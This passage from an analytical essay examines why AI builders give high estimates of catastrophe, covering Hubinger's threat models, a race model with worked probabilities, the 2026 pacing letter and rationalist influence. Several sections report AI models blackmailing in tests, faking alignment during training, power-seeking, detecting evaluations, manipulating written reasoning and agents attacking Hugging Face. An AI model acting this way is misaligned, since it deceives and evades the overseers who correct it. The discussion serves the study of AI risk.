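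Insider knowledge explains changes in builders' estimates better than it explains why the estimates are high. Hinton and Bengio don't work at a frontier lab, yet their figures overlap with Amodei's. Mann has the same access as Amodei and gives a lower range. Several of the reasons Amodei and Christiano give for their growing concern are also public, including the Hugging Face incident and the new mathematical results. An outsider who finds their argument weak therefore can't assume that private information would make it convincing.

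### A familiar model and an unfamiliar successor

Builders know today's models well, but that knowledge may not carry over to the next ones. Pachocki describes modern AI as "grown more than designed", according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026). Engineers choose the data and the training method, but the training process sets the billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can fully work out from those numbers why it behaves as it does. Staff therefore learn how a model behaves largely by using and testing it, which they can't do until it exists.

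This could change the prediction from risk perception research. In the earlier example, an engineer familiar with today's models gave them ratings that averaged 3.2 on the five scales of the dread factor, compared with 5.8 for the outsider. Suppose the same engineer now rates a superintelligent successor, again with invented numbers, giving 3 for voluntariness as before, 2 for control, 7 for catastrophe, and 6 each for dread and fatality. With the control scale reversed, the average is 5.6, the same as for nuclear power.

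The successor also scores high on the unknown factor, even for builders, because it is completely new, scientists understand it poorly, and it has no accident record. But lay people's risk ratings depended only weakly on that factor, so the expected loss of control probably explains a high estimate better than newness does.

Hubinger, for example, is pleased with the present but worried about the future. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, he considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between the values that Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, and a median human would each hold after ideal reflection, he would probably pick the model's.

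Hubinger remains worried because he thinks researchers have so far faced only the easy versions of the problem. When people can understand what a model did, they can spot bad behaviour and train it away. If a system is smarter than its overseers, they may not be able to tell good work from bad. They must then rely on the model behaving well for the right reasons, because they can't check every case. Early in 2024 he described three ways this could go wrong and estimated how likely each was to become a catastrophic problem.

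| Threat | How it would arise | Odds in early 2024 | Hubinger's view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Learning to predict text gives a model harmful goals of its own | 5–10% | Lowered to 1–5% |
| Misaligned personas | Further training brings out a harmful character | 10–15% | Seen, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Long-horizon training | Rewards for long-run success in the world produce an agent that seeks power | 20–25% | Hardly seen yet, and still the most worrying |

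The threats could overlap, so his odds for each can't be added up to get a p(doom), but they show which evidence has changed his mind. He lowered his odds for the first threat because models trained only to predict text kept behaving like predictors as they grew.

The second threat arises because a language model can imitate many characters, and reinforcement learning favours whichever scores best. A weak model scores badly when it imitates a superintelligence, so training favours simpler characters, including easily recognised villains from fiction about AI. Hubinger thinks blackmail by models in tests comes from such characters. A stronger model could score well by acting as it predicts a real superintelligence would. If that character were misaligned, it would be much better than the fictional villains at hiding its misalignment.

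The third threat could arise if a lab trained an AI chief executive to make money over many years. Money, influence and protection from shutdown help with almost any long-term goal, so training would reward pursuing them. An agent that had developed its own goals would also have a reason to behave well during training, to keep the lab from changing those goals. Its good behaviour would earn full reward whatever its goals were, so training would no longer correct them. When Hubinger wrote this, labs were doing little training on such long tasks, but he thought they were clearly moving towards it.

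### The charge of speculation

Critics object that builders give more weight to a story about future systems than to what they can observe. Daily users of AI see it make mistakes and need supervision. When Patel published an essay predicting superintelligence by 2030, a reader who used AI at work every day replied, "this is not what I am seeing at all". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that present models learn too poorly to do many jobs, but his prediction depends on their getting better.

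AI's recent history favours Patel on this point. Even exact knowledge of how badly models wrote code in 2022 would have been a poor guide to how well they write it in 2026. But this history supports predictions about AI's capabilities much more than predictions that AI will turn against people, and some of the evidence on alignment has been reassuring.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes researchers whose worries have eased. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough. He argues that models learn about human values from their training text, and that progress has been smooth enough for people to make mistakes and correct them. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, partly because current models are better aligned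 than he expected.

The usual reply is that these successes come from systems that people can still oversee. Leike told Transformer that researchers are doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't yet truly superhuman. Greenblatt has found methods for overseeing smarter systems more promising than he expected, but thinks many things will break down once models far exceed human ability. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an older Cold Takes essay, distinguishes two difficulties. Early models were too simple to show behaviour such as deception, so studying them was like testing human medicines only on mice. Also, nobody has ever dealt with anything vastly more capable than people.

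The first difficulty has eased. Amodei says that studying the alignment of 2023's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but that today's models offer many useful lessons. The second difficulty remains, and Garriga-Alonso and Hubinger disagree most about it. Garriga-Alonso expects models to change gradually enough for the lessons to carry over, while Hubinger expects some of the lessons to fail just when people can no longer see the failure.

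Some builders give a high estimate of the risk even though they think the problem is solvable. Amodei rejects the idea that AI comes with a fixed chance of disaster, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he says the right choices can make the risks "very small". Greenblatt has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misaligned AI down to 7%. A high estimate may therefore partly reflect doubt that companies and governments will do what is needed, especially while labs are racing each other.

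The critics are on firmer ground when they ask what evidence would show that the fear is mistaken. Lawfare, a legal publication, quotes Amodei as saying that the search for evidence of danger must be able to "turn up evidence of a lack of danger". Hubinger's and Dalrymple's lower figures show that good news can change builders' minds, but good news from tests may come to mean less. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes a safety test. If a misaligned model passes only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to

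(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2%.

If a misaligned model hides well enough to pass a test 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that it is misaligned only to 18%. Hubinger reports signs that models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested, which would help misaligned models pass more often.

Hubinger mainly hopes to get better evidence from interpretability, research that examines what happens inside a model. He argues that a more capable model may be more convincing when it acts aligned, but won't clearly be better at keeping signs of deception out of its own thinking. He also wants more experiments on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned, because the researchers already know what is wrong with them and can check whether a method finds it. OpenAI has relied heavily on a simpler method, reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Pachocki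 says this is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating what they write.

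## Builders as people with little control over a race

Builders may also give high estimates because they control their own model but not the race between labs, so they lack much of the reassurance that control normally gives insiders. Someone at a careful lab may expect a catastrophe from a model built elsewhere, or from their own lab's model after competition shortens its testing.

The race matters because safety work takes time. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that this will hold even if AI systems do most of the alignment research, because they too will need time to do it before someone builds the next generation.

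If the race causes much of the fear, builders should give much lower estimates of the risk when they imagine the labs slowing down together. The few statements on this point fit that prediction. Greenblatt assumed international coordination when giving the figure of 7%, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

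### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed mathematically how competition can lead teams to accept a risk that none of them wants. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

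*c* − *s*,

and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions matter. With probability *s* its AI is a success, and with probability 1 − *s* it causes a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore runs a 30% risk.

The number *µ* determines how much skill counts compared with recklessness. If *µ* is 1, the weakest team can match the most capable one by dropping every precaution while the other keeps all of its own. If *µ* is 10, dropping every precaution closes only a tenth of the gap between them.

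Teams can also care who wins. Each values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Each of the *n* teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But whenever it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n* on average. Teams keep cutting precautions until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at

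*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or they choose total safety if this comes to 1 or more. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams the risk is 80%.

Both of the two teams would prefer a safer race. At equilibrium each has a 1/2 chance of winning and then a 1/2 chance of success, so its prospects are worth 1/4. If both took full precautions, they would be worth 1/2. But a team that takes full precautions alone wins only one time in eight. The reckless team wins the other seven times and still runs a 50% risk, so the overall risk is

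7/8 × 50% ≈ 44%.

The careful team gave up most of its chance of winning, which lowered the risk by only about 6 percentage points. Its staff could reasonably expect disaster to be almost equally likely whatever they did.

The table adds the cases in which teams know more, and a lower level of enmity. It gives the risk of disaster when *µ* = 1, calculated from the model's equations. (The printed formula for the second row contains an error, so those figures come from the integral it was meant to solve.)

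| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In all these cases, more teams and more enmity between them mean more risk. More surprisingly, information also raises risk, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind must cut precautions to stay ahead. In the model, risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's strength, including its own. But if enmity is low and skill counts for little, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' strengths than for each to know only its own.

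More teams can also make the race safer in one situation, when each team knows only its own skill and skill strongly affects who wins. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

These percentages are not forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues assume that precautions only slow a team down, that the first AI decides the whole outcome and that taking every precaution removes all risk. A real lab may feel less pressure to cut corners, because it can attract customers by being careful or learn from safety tests how to build a better product. The teams in the model also can't leave the race, make a deal or be regulated. But they judge their own risk correctly, and a real team that overrated its precautions could be more dangerous than any of them.

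### Why someone who fears AI might keep building it

Real labs can leave the race. Suppose that a lab's leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 25% if a rival leads and at 20% if they lead themselves, because they expect to be more careful. They have a one-in-three chance of leading. If they stay in, the risk is

1/3 × 20% + 2/3 × 25% ≈ 23.3%.

If the lab's leaders leave the race, the probability of catastrophe is 25%. Staying lowers it by about 1.7 percentage points, unless the lab's presence speeds up the race enough to cancel that reduction. Leaders who believe these numbers can put the chance of catastrophe at almost one in four and still consider building AI the responsible choice.

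The benefit is small, though, and it depends on the leaders' opinion of themselves. If the risk under their leadership is really 24%, staying lowers the overall risk by only a third of a percentage point, which a slight acceleration of the race would cancel out. Rival labs can make the same calculation. If three labs each believe that catastrophe is five points less likely under their own leadership than under either of the others, all three stay, even though at least two of them are wrong.

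Besides staying in the race or leaving it, a lab can try to make coordination between labs and governments more likely. If coordination would cut the risk to Greenblatt's 7%, making coordination ten percentage points more likely would lower the overall risk by about 1.6 points, almost as much as the lab achieves by staying in the race. A lab might be able to do both, but only if competing doesn't make coordination harder.

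Amodei relies more on Anthropic's influence over rivals, which he calls a "race to the top", than on Anthropic reaching the goal first. In his November 2026 essay, he describes how this influence works in recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He concludes that Anthropic can make the whole industry safer than it would be without the company.

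Amodei acknowledges that a company has more influence over the others when it leads, but that its lead "also accelerates the field". In the stay-or-leave calculation, influence over rivals would lower the 25%, and acceleration would raise both figures. He thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy. The recruitment example suggests how good practices could spread, but it doesn't show that they spread fast enough to make up for the acceleration.

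### What builders said about the race in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration.

A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), copied the list of signatories that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. The list had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the total had passed 1,200 by the next day. Amodei, Pachocki, Hubinger and Coxon all signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) reported that Anthropic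 and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

A signature is only weak evidence that someone sees a high risk of catastrophe, because the signatories asked only for the ability to slow down. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed without believing the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that careless pacing could do more harm than good.

The personal comments are better evidence that some builders feel they have little control. In akrolsmir's copy, OpenAI's Leo Gao describes a "deadly race" that no single participant is willing to leave. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, thinks competition is forcing labs to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic thinks the labs can slow down only if everyone does. Swante Scholz of Google worries that Google is contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. But only 70 signatories had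 left a comment, and they may have been more worried than the rest.

Company leaders describe a similar trap. Altman told reporters that pacing AI as models grew more capable was "in everyone's interest" and that OpenAI had helped word the letter, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, as in the two-team race above, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

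In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps, which need progressively more cooperation:

- Each lab gives outside evaluators continuous access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this are legally difficult without government support.
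- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Hassabis had already supported having the ability to slow down, according to Google researcher Stephanie Chan's comment on the July letter. The leaders of all four companies discussed earlier had thus expressed some support for pacing, including the two who avoid giving a number for the risk. Agreement on details has been harder to reach. Amodei's November proposals for legislation, which included speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

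*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the company's October prospectus for investors that Anthropic would accept the evaluators on its own but would pace its development only if the whole industry did. Pachocki was more hopeful about labs acting individually. In a passage that Sloan (2026) quotes in *Pacing consensus*, he wrote that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs had shared safety standards.

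### Whether "someone else will build it" is an excuse

The belief that AI will arrive anyway is convenient for people who want to build it. Musk said in June 2025 that he had held back on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather take part than watch. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, quotes this remark and describes how an engineer might reason similarly. The engineer thinks everyone will probably die, quitting would barely change the odds, and the job pays very well in the meantime.

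The same essay treats this as only a small part of the explanation, and gives more weight to optimism and to a culture that has grown used to extreme risk. It also suggests that the argument about China may be a later justification. Lab researchers now often say that China will build the technology if they don't, but they did not give that reason when OpenAI began.

Labs also help to cause the race they complain about. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning it and is preparing to sell shares to the public. He rejects the idea that any particular future for AI is inevitable, because regulation can change what companies find profitable. Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that Coxon, when he left Anthropic, accused the company of racing to reach superintelligence first because it believed itself to be the only responsible lab. Amodei denies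 that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But the stay-or-leave calculation shows why that would be tempting, since a lab that trusts only itself will estimate a lower risk if it improves its chance of leading.

Fatalism about the race may also have helped cause it. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* observes that people worried about extinction had historically dismissed efforts to slow AI down. One alternative was to build a safer system before anyone built a ruinous one. If enough talented people follow that plan, they create several of the competing teams in the model.

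Leaders may also have more power than they admit. When all the teams in the model know one another's capability, the leading team can take precautions in proportion to its lead. A lab three months ahead could similarly spend about three months on safety without losing first place. OpenAI paused parts of its model development after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and was still announcing major breakthroughs in September. Investors might object to a longer delay, but Anthropic's seven co-founders will jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters after the company goes public, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

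In a September 2026 letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to coordinate on pacing themselves. That would put the responsibility back on the companies, several of which were asking the federal government to act.

Builders can reply that they have some control, but too little. A three-month lead is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment work, and once a lab has used up its lead, a less careful rival may take the lead. Labs that agree to slow down together may also break competition law. US officials have discouraged them too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America couldn't pause because "the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported.

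This reply is strong against the demand that one lab stop alone, but weaker against the demand that it do more to make a joint slowdown possible. In a forum discussion of Anthropic's June statement, *When AI builds itself*, one commenter thought it defensible for the company to say, in effect, that anyone who could stop every lab should do so, Anthropic included. Another asked what the company could do by itself in the meantime. For example, it could, without any rival's consent, give major investors the right to sue if it broke or changed its safety policy within five years.

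Even if "someone else will build it" is partly an excuse for building AI, it gives builders no reason to exaggerate the danger. A builder who only wanted to feel better about the work could decide that the risk was small, which the affect heuristic would also predict. Believing that AI will arrive anyway removes some of the pressure to do that, because builders can then justify staying in the job while still thinking the risk is high.

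The race can't fully explain a high estimate, however, because Huang and LeCun know about it too and aren't alarmed. A race makes AI look more dangerous mainly to people who already think building it safely is difficult.

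## The influence of the rationalist and effective altruist communities

Many builders thought that AI would be hard to make safe before they worked at a frontier lab. Some came from two overlapping communities. The rationalist community is the network around the website LessWrong, which has discussed AI catastrophe since the late 2000s. Effective altruism is a movement that directs money and careers to where its members think they will do most good, and AI risk is among its main causes. People from both helped found, fund and staff the labs. Risk perception research predicts how working with a technology changes a person's judgment. If these builders were worried before they took the job, that research has the order backwards for them.

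The worry is older than either community. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. The two communities turned this fear into a subject people could study, fund and make a career of.

### How the founders met these ideas

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, came across his writing in 2007 or 2008 and met him in California in March 2009. In a later talk, Tallinn recalled leaving after four hours convinced that Yudkowsky's argument deserved to be taken seriously, although his institute was outside both industry and academia. Tallinn was most persuaded by the idea that an AI might repeatedly improve itself. In *Jaan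 Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, he traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 but says he learned it from Yudkowsky's blog posts.

Shane Legg came across similar ideas even earlier. According to TIME, he was a software engineer when he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and concluded that AI had a 50% chance of reaching human level by 2028. He started a doctorate in AI in 2003 and founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010.

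DeepMind's early investors also had links to Yudkowsky. Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel at an annual conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel funded, according to the database LittleSis. Hassabis apparently won Thiel's attention with chess rather than AI risk. He knew that Thiel loved the game and spent a year preparing to talk to him about it, Business Insider reports, and Thiel later invested about $2.25 million. Tallinn approached Hassabis after a talk in early 2011, then invested and joined the board. Tallinn has said he invested in AI start-ups so that he could hang around in their kitchens and talk about safety. He pointed out in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund's stake in DeepMind was only about 1%.

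OpenAI's links to these communities came through books as well as money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also worked on the race model described earlier, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. In one of its thought experiments, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills people so that it can use every available resource to make them. *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink says the book had a big influence on Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the "doomer" canon inspired Altman to found the company. Both are other people's accounts of what influenced the two men.

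The financial link is better documented. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-maker guided by effective altruist principles, announced $30 million for OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The announcement disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei have since married, and she is now president of Anthropic.

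However, OpenAI was not simply the community's creation. It had other significant sources of funding, and it initiated contact with Open Philanthropy. At its launch, it had also emphasized giving many people access to AI, a strategy Open Philanthropy thought might be dangerous.

Anthropic had closer ties to these communities from the start. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* reports that Tallinn met Amodei through MIRI and led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million. He also argued for putting a former head of MIRI on its board. He worried at the time that adding another lab would speed up the race, and by 2023 he thought his strategy of steering AI through investment had failed.

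Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk all had some contact with these ideas or with the people who promoted them. This contact helps explain why all four treat catastrophe as a serious possibility, but not why only Amodei and Musk give it a high numerical probability.

### Where p(doom) came from

The custom of stating the risk as a number also came from these communities. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to write "p(doom)", in a LessWrong comment in May 2009. Rationalists and AI researchers used the shorthand for years before it reached the news in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. In September 2026, Axios described an online panic among people who hadn't known that leading researchers routinely calculated the odds of extinction.

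In most occupations, people with a vague fear of disaster never have to put a percentage on it. AI's builders may therefore look unusual partly because their social circle expects them to give one. That expectation can explain why someone gives a number at all, but not why the number is 25% rather than 1%.

The communities' influence may also distort the risk estimates people report. Isaac King argues in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that people have started giving high figures to show that they belong to the group. Although Yudkowsky puts the risk above 95%, he also objects to how p(doom) is used socially, comparing it to "some sort of weird astrological sign" in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*. He adds that few people have the training to express such a number meaningfully, and that people with the same number may expect very different things to happen.

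### Books, grants and career advice

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) is the most detailed study of this culture. Ahmed and colleagues describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They argue that it sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, decides to work on AI risk and takes a job building language models at a tech company.

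Shazeda Ahmed told Overthink that many newcomers had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, physics or philosophy. They read the same few books, including *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's work on effective altruism.

Career advice then helps people turn their interest into a job. 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, advises people on how to do good through their work. Its longest problem profile is about AI catastrophe and, according to Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, is meant for readers who know little about the movement. Longterm Wiki, an online compilation, says in *80,000 Hours* that the organisation has made AI safety a priority since 2016 and reports more than 3,000 significant changes of career plan. The same site says that 78% of alumni of MATS, a training programme, work in alignment, and that more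 than 40% of Anthropic's fellows get full-time jobs. These figures show that many people reach safety teams this way, but many of them might have found such work anyway.

Funding has also grown. Much of effective altruism's money now goes to AI, and some early members no longer recognise the movement, according to 34th Street (2026). But people can accept the money without sharing the movement's beliefs. Sam Bankman-Fried, the since-disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire, set up a large fund for such causes in 2022. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed told Hendrix (2024) about computer science professors who used the fund's grants to take a semester off teaching without asking about its aims.

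### How a lab can fill with worried people

These links could lead to high estimates of risk inside the labs in three ways. People who are already worried about AI may be more likely to take jobs there, the communities' arguments may persuade staff, or staff may defer to community members they respect.

The first is a selection effect, a pattern produced by who joins a group. Suppose that 10,000 engineers are good enough to work at a frontier lab, and that 500 of them, or 5%, put the risk of catastrophe high. A new lab presents itself as unusually careful. It recruits 10% of the worried engineers and 1% of the rest, which gives it 50 worried recruits and 95 others. The worried share of its recruits is

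50 ÷ (50 + 95) ≈ 34%.

High estimates are about seven times as common in the lab as among engineers generally, even though nobody has changed their mind. If half of the worried recruits and a tenth of the others then choose to join the safety team, worried people make up about 72% of it. That could explain why safety researchers give such high estimates even if most other lab staff don't.

The surveys described earlier suggest that real selection wouldn't need to be this strong. On similar questions, 41% of AI authors and at least 75% of the safety leaders at the 2026 summit put the risk at 10% or more. Selection alone could turn 41% into 75% if people with high estimates were

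(0.75 ÷ 0.25) ÷ (0.41 ÷ 0.59) ≈ 4.3

times as likely as other researchers to end up at the summit. Since the summit was by invitation, a factor of that size is quite believable. It still leaves open why so many AI authors, most of whom have no known tie to these communities, gave such high answers in the first place.

Some selection happens at the interview. Legg told TIME that he would talk to applicants about how soon human-level AI could arrive and what risks it could pose, to see how comfortable they were with a subject many people found "completely bonkers". Such interviews favour people who take the idea seriously, but not necessarily pessimists. Legg himself said in 2023 that he and others had a 70% chance of solving the alignment problem by 2028.

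### Persuasion and deference

Tallinn is a clear example of someone persuaded by argument. He says programming taught him to judge an argument separately from the person making it, so he looks for a "bug" in it, as he would in a program. When he finds none, he gives the conclusion some probability. People persuaded this way can say why they believe something, and better arguments or evidence should change their minds. Hubinger and Dalrymple both lowered some of their estimates after seeing how current models behaved, as one would expect if arguments had persuaded them.

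Tallinn also deliberately lent the argument his own reputation, because he had noticed that influential people judged it by who was making it. One of his first successes was with the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, describes sharing a taxi with Tallinn, who thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. According to Tallinn, Price had heard the arguments many times before and took them seriously only once someone known for practical work in software did. The two then founded a research centre at Cambridge with the astronomer Martin Rees, which gave the subject more prestige. Tallinn jokes that the centre's main contribution was to answer the question "existential risks? says who?"

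Deference can even produce an information cascade, in which people sensibly follow those before them until the group's agreement contains almost no new information. For example, people might decide one after another whether AI is dangerous, each starting from even odds. Each person studies the question privately, which gives the right answer two times out of three, and hears all the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them.

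The first person reports what their own study found. If both that study and the second person's suggest danger, both people say "dangerous". The third person then has good reason to say "dangerous" even if their own study suggests safety, because two findings outweigh one. Since the third person would have said "dangerous" either way, the fourth learns nothing from that answer and is in the same position. Everyone who follows repeats the verdict, so a hundred people may agree based on only two studies.

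Suppose AI is in fact safe. The chance that the first two people both get it wrong is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the chance that both get it right is 4/9. Otherwise they disagree, their findings cancel out, and the next two people start again. (This assumes that a person facing evenly balanced evidence goes with their own finding.) The chance that the group settles on the wrong verdict is therefore

(1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 20%.

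Someone working alone would be wrong 33% of the time, so each person can reasonably follow the others. But if a hundred people had shared their private findings instead, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

People can repeat a p(doom) without knowing the reasons behind it, so it could feed a cascade in which people adopt a view because others hold it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that Ahmed and colleagues found heavy reliance on trust and reputation, with a risk that everyone comes to think alike. People who organise AI safety groups worry about this too. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that reading group members may skim the texts and leave believing conclusions they don't understand.

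These communities may hear few outside objections. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyses more than 6,000 papers and finds only fragile connections between research on AI safety and research on AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination. Insiders who dissent can also suffer for it. Two researchers who criticised the methods of existential risk research said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish and whether funders would turn against them.

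The community's estimates of the risk of catastrophe vary too much for its members to be simply copying one another. MacAskill gives 1% to 10%, Ord 10% and Yudkowsky more than 95%, and newcomers read all three. Members also publish their reasoning at great length, so others can check it. People are more likely to adopt from one another the belief that the danger deserves attention than any particular number.

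A cascade can also spread reassurance. Until 2023 most AI researchers dismissed Legg's forecast, and a young researcher who saw eminent professors ignore the subject could have concluded, without checking, that it was nonsense. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that the AI safety field avoided academia's drawbacks by building its own institutions, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. Deference also made Hinton sound less worried, because he lowered his public estimate to allow for other people's views.

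### What the critics add

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace both the labs and the safety movement to what they call the TESCREAL bundle. *Whose Safety?* (2026) lists its seven parts as transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Adherents of several of these look forward to technology transforming humanity or spreading it through space, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that the bundle continues the eugenics tradition of trying to improve the human stock.

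Torres, who spent ten years in the movement, told Hendrix that the profit motive explains at most half of what the leading AI companies do. Torres attributed the rest to a belief that superintelligence will bring either utopia or, by default, destruction. This belief may be the best available explanation of why company leaders can be both frightened and enthusiastic. Unlike the affect heuristic, it makes both the benefits and the dangers look enormous. It also fits Amodei's odds, which do not include a mixed result.

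The theory explains differences between individuals less well. Legg took his forecast from Kurzweil, a famous optimist, and later worried about safety but remained hopeful that researchers would solve the problem. Torres also thinks that people would almost certainly not be talking about human-level AI now without these ideologies. That is hard to test, but Wiener and Good had described machines escaping human control or improving themselves decades before LessWrong existed. The eugenics charge concerns the movement's values and whom it wants to protect, so it can be a serious objection to the movement without affecting the chance that an AI system escapes control.

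Andrew Ng offers a more ordinary explanation in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He describes people who make a mild statement about AI's dangers, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time. They may then feel they have to stay consistent with what they have said. This could explain why some estimates rise or do not fall, though not why Hubinger and Dalrymple lowered theirs. Ng says that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that arguments about substance should matter most.

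### Worry from outside

The communities do not seem to be the whole explanation, because people with no connection to them have also become worried. Hinton and Bengio, who had thought Legg's forecast "pretty crazy", became alarmed in 2023, after long careers in mainstream academic research. When ChatGPT appeared, Ahmed noticed that many sceptics on the fringes of the safety community suddenly became concerned too. They had been hearing the arguments for some time, so the model's performance probably changed their minds.

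These late converts aren't a fully independent check, because the communities had spent more than a decade developing and spreading the arguments the converts came to accept. But the converts had at first resisted those arguments, when they had the expertise to judge them and colleagues who dismissed them, so neither selection into a safety job nor deference to the rationalists explains their change of mind very well. The AI authors' median of 5% also suggests that moderate worry is common well beyond the communities. Community influence better explains the gap between that 5% and the safety leaders' 25%.

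The history of these communities matters mainly for deciding how much weight to give their members' agreement. Amodei, Christiano and Karnofsky shared a house and a circle of colleagues in 2017, so their later agreement that the risk is serious is weaker evidence than the agreement of three strangers would be. How they came to their belief doesn't show that it is false. Whether they are right depends on questions such as whether people can oversee a system smarter than they are.

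## Commercial, recruiting and status reasons to voice concern

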